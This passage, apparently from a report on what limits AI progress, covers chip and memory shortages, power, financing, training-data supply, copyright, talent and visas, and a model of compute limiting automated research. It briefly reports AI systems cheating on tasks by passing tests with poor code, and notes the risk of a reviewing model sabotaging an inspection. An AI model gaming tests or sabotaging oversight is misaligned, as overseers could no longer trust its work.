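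The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Each new generation of chips worsens the shortage by using more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four chip designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025.

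Logic dies have been easier to get. The same four designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic output in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because phones and computers use such dies too. An AI company can outbid a phone maker for existing capacity, but nobody outside AI has much high-bandwidth memory to give up. Getting logic dies will become harder as the next generation of AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of advanced output.

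In 2024 Epoch correctly identified packaging and memory as the weak points in chip production, though it expected power to be the tighter limit overall. New power stations in the United States were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and transformers can take two years to arrive. A company can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants for its own use, often in under two years. Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which a company able to buy the chips could probably afford.

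Opposition can also delay a project. Transmission lines often face political resistance, and two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Local opponents of a data centre have more leverage when the developer can't easily build elsewhere. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for a one-gigawatt data centre existed but that a site for five gigawatts would be hard to find. Opposition therefore threatens the largest campuses more than it threatens total supply, because companies can spread their computing power over many smaller campuses.

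### Whether the money will last

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few AI labs can pay that from their own revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed more than its revenue could cover. In November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of infrastructure when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

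A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, so Anthropic did not borrow most of this money itself. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has made a similar promise about the rent.

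Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right in 2026 for Anthropic, whose revenue grew enormously after lenders made many of these commitments. But its financing also depended heavily on two suppliers with strong credit, and they cannot guarantee unlimited amounts. The cloud companies that have paid for most of the buildout also face financial limits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest of them will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their investment was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow or draw on savings.

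An article in The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data centres will need 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could cost almost $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. These companies are smaller than Google and find it harder to borrow. The two views are compatible if money limits the smaller companies now and would limit the leaders later, once yearly spending reached several trillion dollars.

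### What labs did when compute ran short

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money on idle chips if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little.

To ration its computing power, Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools, such as the AI agent OpenClaw, from running on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. The magazine reported the same pressure at OpenAI, which began closing its video generator Sora as its coding assistant Codex reached four million developers a week. Anthropic also agreed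 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

Demand for computing power may keep growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the world's chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In late 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests to a large open model, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of AI agents. Epoch put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity should therefore have been ample for chatbots, but may already have been too low for agents. The demand figures are rough because they rely on sources such as Google's total traffic and the token allowances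 of engineers at Apple. Software and hardware improvements have also helped with long requests. Epoch found in November 2026 that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

Usage caps are good evidence that customers wanted more than a lab could supply at the price it charged, but weaker evidence that its research was short of chips. A lab may cap usage to reserve chips for its experiments, and it could also raise prices to reduce demand. Still, fast-growing sales make it harder to keep chips free for research.

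### How far better methods can make up for scarce chips

Rising algorithmic efficiency lets a lab do more with the chips it has, but estimates of how fast it rises differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better pre-training cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 each year. They also list two later estimates, of 3.5 and 10, that include post-training as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's LLaMA models to estimate gains of between fourfold and eightfold a year, depending on the model generation and the method. One of its 95% intervals ran from 1, meaning no gain, to 10.

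Some of the disagreement may arise because efficiency is not a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Even with other improvements from the literature, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

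The missing gains appeared at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models with two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and a later decision to train models on more data for their size accounted for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

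That still leaves part of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained, and the extrapolation is very long. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also says that gains might depend on scale, but it had too little data to test this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old inventions that help more as labs add compute, and those gains would fade if compute stopped growing.

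We can roughly estimate the effect of slower compute growth by assuming that ability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute. Suppose the leading labs run out of room to expand and their training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. If efficiency still triples each year, the product grows 7.5-fold instead of 12-fold, and a year's progress at the old rate takes about 15 months. With the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, it takes 14 months, so the exact rate matters little here. Whether efficiency gains depend on compute matters more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but 1.5-fold at small scale. If slower compute growth reduced efficiency gains from the first rate to the second, a year's progress would take about 21 months. This is pessimistic, because a lab with a large but slowly growing stock of chips would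 still get the full benefit of any new method that works best at large scale.

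## Whether AI is running short of training data

Data was the least certain of the four limits in Epoch's 2024 projection. The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are about a tenth the size of the public text that Epoch considers usable. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes two contrary views, Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". The more serious shortage for AGI is probably of examples and feedback in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer.

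### How the forecast works

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text people had written. They projected the size of training sets in two ways, by extending the historical trend of more than 50% growth a year and by working out how much text future compute budgets would require.

In the 2024 revision, the second method uses two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C = 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Combining the two gives D = √(20C/6), so 100 times as much compute requires only 10 times as much text.

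In 2022, Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text by counting the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assuming that these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality training set. That gave about 9 trillion words. Epoch's median estimate for when this text would run out was mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. It expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

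The 2024 revision moved the median to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* attributes the change to two research findings. Carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

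The date also depends on how much text labs use per parameter. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. If frontier labs used 100 tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, and at 2,000 it would have run out in 2025.

### How the forecast has fared

The 2022 forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to the model descriptions in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The forecast's central estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text was nine trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's training set was larger than that estimate in the year forecast for the shortage. Training sets kept growing afterwards because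 the forecast used too narrow a definition of high-quality text. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that even when the 2024 date was making headlines, the study's leader did not expect AI companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

The 2028 date now looks slightly early. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2026 model on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about twice as many as Llama 3 used two years earlier. At the historical growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, reported in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the increase would have been sevenfold. The leading American labs may use far more text than DeepSeek, but they rarely publish the size of their training sets.

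In the median forecast, text runs out when a training run reaches 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the largest known run. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from the end of 2026, they would reach that size in spring 2030. If models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, text would run out at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which the largest runs would reach in autumn 2028.

A lab that had run short of good text would stop growing its training sets, so slow growth in training sets does not prove that text is plentiful. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in pre-training growth to a lack of chips and to labs finding cheaper ways to improve models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from pre-training. Both explanations could be partly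 right.

Estimates of the stock of training text still differ by a factor of 30. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and says that training sets are approaching that limit. DeepSeek's training set is more than three times that size, so either the figure is too low or models learn a good deal from text that the Report would not count as high-quality public text.

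### How developers stretched the supply

The simplest response to a shortage of training data is to train on the same text more than once, which is already necessary for most languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* calculates that a model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, and most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than that.

Filtering has done more for English. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, and its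 makers trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

These gains overlap, however. Changing both data and design improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. The largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, while the largest known training run used about 50 million times as much. Strict filtering may help large models less, because they need so much text that they would have to repeat a small, clean dataset dozens of times. A larger, less strictly filtered dataset then works better.

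Labs can also use AI models to generate training text, known as synthetic data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, enough to exceed DeepSeek's training set within a year. But when successive models train on their predecessors' output, they lose rare knowledge and quickly get worse, according to research reviewed in *RePro* (2025). Mixing in human text reduces the damage. *RePro* itself describes a way to recycle existing web text for pre-training, which could recover some of the text that filters discard.

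Paying people to write ordinary text would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Labs instead buy small amounts of material from experts. Under Project Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

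Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces the most training data from a given amount of human work, because a model can attempt each human-supplied problem many times. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from them. Generating the attempts takes compute, and so does scoring them with software or a judge model. The method works only where the lab can reliably score the attempts.

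### Why the limit differs by field

Suppose a model has to fix a program that sorts dates incorrectly, and programmers have written tests for it. The model writes 1,000 possible fixes. If the tests take ten seconds per fix, 100 machines can check them all in under two minutes. Perhaps 30 pass, and training makes the model more likely to write code like those. But code can pass a test without being good, and Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks.

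Mathematics can be even easier to check. If a model's answer to x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 is x = 2, a program can confirm it by substituting the number, which gives 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0. A program can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

In biology, suppose a model designs 1,000 versions of an enzyme that should keep working at high temperatures. Technicians have to make the DNA, grow cells that produce each enzyme, purify it, heat it and measure how well it still works. If that takes four weeks, the model gets 13 rounds of feedback a year. The measurements also vary between batches, so the technicians have to repeat some.

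Existing records can replace some of this work. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects AI to need similar databases for a broader range of molecules. But a large quantity of data is not enough. Sequencing machines produce enormous amounts of genetic data, but a DNA sequence alone does not show whether a drug will work.

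In management, feedback on decisions is slow and noisy. Suppose weekly one-to-one meetings raise a sales team's chance of meeting its yearly target from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would need about 1,600 teams with the meetings and 1,600 without, and it would have to wait a year for the results, however much computing power it had. Few companies have 3,200 comparable teams. An AI could pool records from many companies, but those companies would also differ in their products, customers and staff, and any of these differences might explain the results.

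### Whether data will limit general ability

Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods have the same effect as a larger dataset. If so, labs need less text each year to reach a given ability, and data should not become a bottleneck.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better datasets. Gains from selecting better text are harder to sustain than gains from methods that learn more from the same text, because there is only so much good text to find, while those methods can keep improving after the supply of new text runs out. A small-scale experiment with data and designs supports Millidge, and most of its datasets were selections from Common Crawl, a single public archive of the web. Epoch AI also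 thinks better data explains much of the progress, but is not convinced that the numbers fully add up.

Running out of text would not stop progress immediately. Epoch AI estimates that developers could still improve models by making them larger while training on the same amount of text. It estimates that, before levelling off, these gains could equal those from up to 100 times more compute with ample text. Images, audio and video might expand the public stock of training data tenfold or more, though a frame of video usually conveys less information than a paragraph, and models' performance on images has lagged behind their performance on text.

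Forethought makes the most detailed argument that data will not hold AI back for long. It predicts that automated researchers would invent methods that learn from as few examples as a person needs. People show that such learning is possible, and learning methods often transfer between fields even when trained models do not. For example, AlphaZero's method worked for mastering both chess and Go, although a network trained on one could not play the other. With a method as efficient as human learning, AI could learn a job from recordings of people doing it. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, that would provide more than 300 years of experience.

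Forethought accepts that training data would be harder to get once AI surpasses the best human experts, because labs couldn't buy better examples from people and AI would have to construct them. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials and code samples from which models learned the old ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an acceleration took.

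That estimate starts from the point at which AI matches human AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay reaching it. Labs have plenty of code but few records that show good judgement about which experiments to run. Forethought also says that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. Recordings are also limited because they show what a manager did but often not whether it was wise. An AI could learn from them to manage about as well as the people it watched, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI, but it would need feedback on results to do better.

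Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI will advance quickly in easily checked work while its broader abilities lag. How likely this is depends mostly on how much training on checkable tasks improves other abilities, which Chan and colleagues call the key question about data. Until there is better evidence of such improvement, limited data is a weak reason to doubt rapid progress in programming and mathematics, but a much better reason to doubt that AGI will follow immediately.

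### Copyright, privacy and public datasets

US courts have distinguished between how companies obtain books and how they use them for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so it needed no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the company, but said that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales might win. Neither ruling binds other courts. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another judge had already rejected a fair-use defence from a company that used legal summaries to train a competing search tool.

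Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 a book. That was more than a fifth of its compute spending that year, but only about two weeks of compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Licences cost the largest labs even less. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or roughly $50 million a year, which is about 0.3% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out.

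Privacy makes more text unavailable for training than copyright does. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, several times the usable public stock. They say that training on this text would gravely violate users' privacy, and that competing companies own different parts of it. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Company records might be more valuable because they show how people do their jobs, but Forethought notes that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

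There is little evidence that any of these rules has measurably slowed a frontier lab. Training sets have grown more slowly than they used to, but chip shortages and the move to reinforcement learning could explain that even if the rules had no effect.

The effect on smaller developers is easier to see, though nobody seems to have measured it reliably. Researchers trained the Pythia models on a public dataset called The Pile, using the same 300 billion tokens in the same order for each model so that other scientists could compare them fairly. The Pile went offline after criticism that it included copyrighted books, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents its replacement, which has 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, enough for a useful small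 model but only a sixteenth of what DeepSeek used in 2026. Universities and start-ups that want more text have to license it or risk a lawsuit like the one Anthropic settled, without the money to settle.

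## The supply of skilled people

Labs can pay experts to write more training data, but experts are in limited supply too. "AI talent" may refer to the researchers who improve the most capable models, the engineers who build products with them, safety researchers, or technical staff in government. A shortage of researchers who improve the most capable models could delay AGI. A shortage of product engineers mostly slows the spread of existing AI, while shortages of safety researchers and government technical staff make the risks harder to manage.

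### Frontier researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. The low end counts technical staff at frontier companies. Counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies would give tens of millions, so the total depends on how many of those people could learn to do the work.

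Total staff at frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year, according to two estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues, for 2022–2024 and 2023–2025. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in less than a year in 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. OpenAI later planned to expand from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. The plan required 12 hires a day, so OpenAI was still aiming to grow fast enough to roughly double its staff in a year. Growth this fast can't last long, because a workforce of 10,000 that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach almost a million in five years.

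The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than total staff. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found that about 40% of the jobs advertised by Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales and marketing. The share was only 6% at Google DeepMind, where 36% of the advertised jobs were in research, but Epoch AI points out that Google's sales organisation handles distribution for DeepMind. If a lab doubles its staff while researchers fall from 50% to 40% of the total, it has only 1.6 times as many researchers as before.

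Pay is the clearest sign that the best researchers are scarce. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Such an offer can make sense when compute budgets are so large. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, so a researcher who made that compute 1% more efficient would be worth about $160 million a year, while Deitke's reported offer averaged about $62 million a year. Few people receive such offers, so the offers are weak evidence about the supply of ordinary research engineers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a broader measure, a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

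Labs also recruit heavily from one another. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These moves may spread ideas, but they don't increase the total number of researchers.

### Engineers who apply AI

Engineers who apply AI are harder to count, because almost any software developer may now work with AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but one person can have many projects, and some projects are hobbies.

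In a 2026 survey by the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, described in HRTech Edge's *AI Talent Shortage Hits Tipping Point*, 72% of employers could not find the skills they needed. That figure covers skills of every kind. Only 20% named AI model and application development, though that made it the most cited skill for the first time.

There is also evidence of a surplus of beginners. The Decoder (2026) reports that Stanford's index found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, alongside a decline in entry-level jobs. A shortage of skilled people and a surplus of beginners can coexist if employers want people with experience. More graduates would then do little to relieve the shortage for several years, and some would struggle to find a first job.

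### Safety researchers

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance and other non-technical safety work, according to a public count based on organisations' websites and publications. In a similar count for 2022, the figures were 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work. The technical workforce grew about 26% a year, much more slowly than the staff of frontier labs.

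These numbers are rough, especially for safety teams inside large companies, and leave out people who work on safety only part of the time. The number of safety papers accepted at major AI conferences rose more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, which suggests that many people outside the organisations counted now do some safety research.

Evidence about hiring is poor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gathered published work on the subject up to late April 2026 and found that the available sources were often outdated or unreliable. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, asked the heads of safety organisations whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. Answers to such questions can't show how many capable applicants employers turned away.

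In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders said there were too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Safety organisations therefore reject promising juniors while reporting a talent shortage. Extra fellowships would only increase the number of juniors waiting for jobs unless funders also paid experienced people to supervise them.

### Fewer researchers are moving to the United States

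The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the decline came in a single year. Part of that drop may reflect a delay in the records, since a database of authors and inventors might not register a move until the person publishes from a new address. According to Fortune (2026), more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

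Part of the decline may be worldwide. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that international moves by people with doctorates in any field fell 19% in a year, and that English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe.

Fewer future researchers are also arriving. Higher Ed Dive's *DHS' 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge* reports that the number of foreign students at US colleges fell 2.7% in 2025–26, and that preliminary figures from surveyed institutions show another 9% drop in autumn 2026. Falling numbers of new students and graduate students drove both declines.

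Courts have stopped two policies that might have made this worse. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge struck down a rule that would have limited most student stays to four years, less than most US doctorates take. The next day another judge suspended guidance that let foreign students do internships as part of their studies only if their degree required every student to do one, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

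### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, is the main way foreign graduates of US universities stay in the country. Most employers compete in a lottery for 85,000 new visas a year, but universities and some other organisations are exempt from the cap. In September 2025 President Trump required a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States.

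The government is not currently collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts threw out the requirement in June 2026. The president extended it for another year in September, and a California court blocked it again on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The government has appealed against the Massachusetts decision and intends to collect the fee if it wins.

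While the fee was in force, employers nearly stopped using the H-1B to hire from abroad. Petitions for workers outside the country fell 91.2%, according to government figures cited by the Institute for Progress, a think tank critical of the fee. The fall deepened from 81% in the first full month to more than 97% in the last. *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, estimates that employers paid the fee fewer than 100 times. It argues that the total number of visas did not fall, because people already in the United States could fill all 85,000 places. More than 180,000 such people had entered the previous year's lottery.

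None of these figures covers AI researchers separately, but a simulation gives some idea of how the fee affected people with doctorates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery on the H-1B* (2026) estimates that 1% of the workers subject to the fee had a doctorate, compared with 7.8% of those exempt. About one in six lottery entrants with doctorates would therefore have been subject to it. Three-quarters of the exempt workers had previously held student visas. Together, the fee and a new lottery that favours higher-paid jobs would raise the share of doctorates among selected workers from 5.7% to about 8%.

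Frontier labs can easily afford the $100,000 H-1B visa fee for a researcher whose pay will far exceed it. Universities have more trouble, because the fee may be more than a junior researcher's annual salary. They also had to pay it for recruits from abroad, even though they are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas.

A separate proposal would do more to stop foreign graduates from staying. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 for all 85,000 visas, including those for people already in the country, though universities would be exempt. The department assumes that the fee would not reduce the number of petitions. The Institute for Progress compares five estimates of how much employers' demand would fall, which range from 63% to 91%. Demand far exceeds supply, so visas would go unused only if demand fell by more than about 65%, as it would under four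 of the five estimates. The department had not issued a final rule by October.

Visa restrictions also move some jobs overseas. According to CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, companies hire 0.4 to 0.9 people abroad for every visa application the government rejects. A researcher who works in London for an American lab still contributes to its models, so visa policy probably affects where AI research happens more than when AGI arrives.

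Canada took the opposite approach in July 2023, when it offered H-1B holders in the United States work permits for up to three years without requiring a job offer. Applicants filled all 10,000 places within two days. Canada still had a net outflow of AI talent in 2025. ThePrint reports a score of −7.1 for Canada, compared with −2.4 for Germany and −16.9 for India. Easy visas attract applicants, but many researchers also want to work where the leading labs and their chips are.

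### Staff for government bodies

Governments need people who can test frontier models and compete for them with the companies that build those models. The UK AI Security Institute has been relatively successful in recruiting them. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay, and its technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

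The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators. Its early contracts for technology specialists started at about €4,000 a month before allowances, a small fraction of what a frontier lab pays.

Some of the AI Office's work has been late. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the obligations it explained took effect. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. More experts might have sped up both documents, but about 1,000 people took part in drafting the code and companies lobbied hard over it, so a lack of staff was at most part of the cause.

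Technical standards for high-risk systems were late too. They come from separate standards bodies that rely on volunteer experts. The missing standards were one reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, started with a budget of about $10 million, less than one year of the pay Meta reportedly offered Deitke. In February 2025 the institute's director left, and news outlets reported plans to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees at its parent agency. Federal agencies had recruited more than 200 AI specialists by mid-2024, but these recruits were easy to dismiss because new federal employees have little job protection.

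Delays caused by staff shortages are harder to identify at the British and American institutes than at the AI Office. Neither institute had comparable legal deadlines, and evaluations that never began for lack of staff leave no public record.

### If AI can do the work before new graduates arrive

A government that funds more doctoral places in 2027 might enrol the extra students in autumn 2028 and see them graduate around 2033. By then their field could be very different. Scher expects AI to do much more of frontier research, and people much less, within the next several years. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

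Experts have tended to favour the slow remedies. In a 2019 survey, CSET asked people with AI doctorates from top US universities what a country most needs to build its supply of AI talent. Of the respondents, 77% ranked a strong university and research system first or second, while openness to foreign talent most often came last. But CSET did not ask which remedy would work fastest. A visa can bring in a trained researcher within months, if the rules last long enough for people to plan around them.

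If AI takes over only part of the research, people who can judge which ideas are worth testing may become more valuable. They usually develop that judgement through years of junior work, which may be the easiest work to automate. A lab that stops hiring beginners could save money now but run short of experienced researchers later. If AI could do all of the research, that shortage would disappear, and the number of AI systems doing research would depend on how many chips there were to run them.

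Governments would still need their own experts, and might need them more. Scher, who examines how countries could verify a ban on certain AI research, notes that the small number of human experts limits how many people inspectors would have to watch. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human experts. Inspectors could use AI to search a company's code for banned research, but someone would have to check that the reviewing model had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the inspection. Students who start a doctorate in 2028 would finish too late to work on an agreement signed before 2033, so governments would have to borrow people who already have the skills from universities and companies, or pay enough to hire them.

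## Economic models of whether scarce compute would stop AI speeding up its own research

AI systems that do AI research could build better versions of themselves, which could lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or compute. The main objection is that researchers also need compute for experiments, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Economists have modelled this objection mathematically. Their models show which measurements the outcome depends on, but they cannot settle whether the acceleration will happen.

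### How a fixed amount of compute could cap progress

The standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other is:

Y = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which AI methods improve, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. Each equals 1 at today's level. ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ puts it below 1 and makes labour and compute complements.

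If compute stays at 1, ρ is −0.2 and research labour grows a hundredfold, L^ρ is 100^−0.2, or about 0.4, and the bracket is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Raising 0.7 to the power of −5 gives about 6, so a hundred times the labour makes progress six times as fast. Adding more labour pushes L^ρ towards zero, but the bracket cannot fall below 0.5, so progress can never be more than 0.5^−5, or 32, times as fast as today.

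Small changes in ρ move that ceiling a long way:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 2 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

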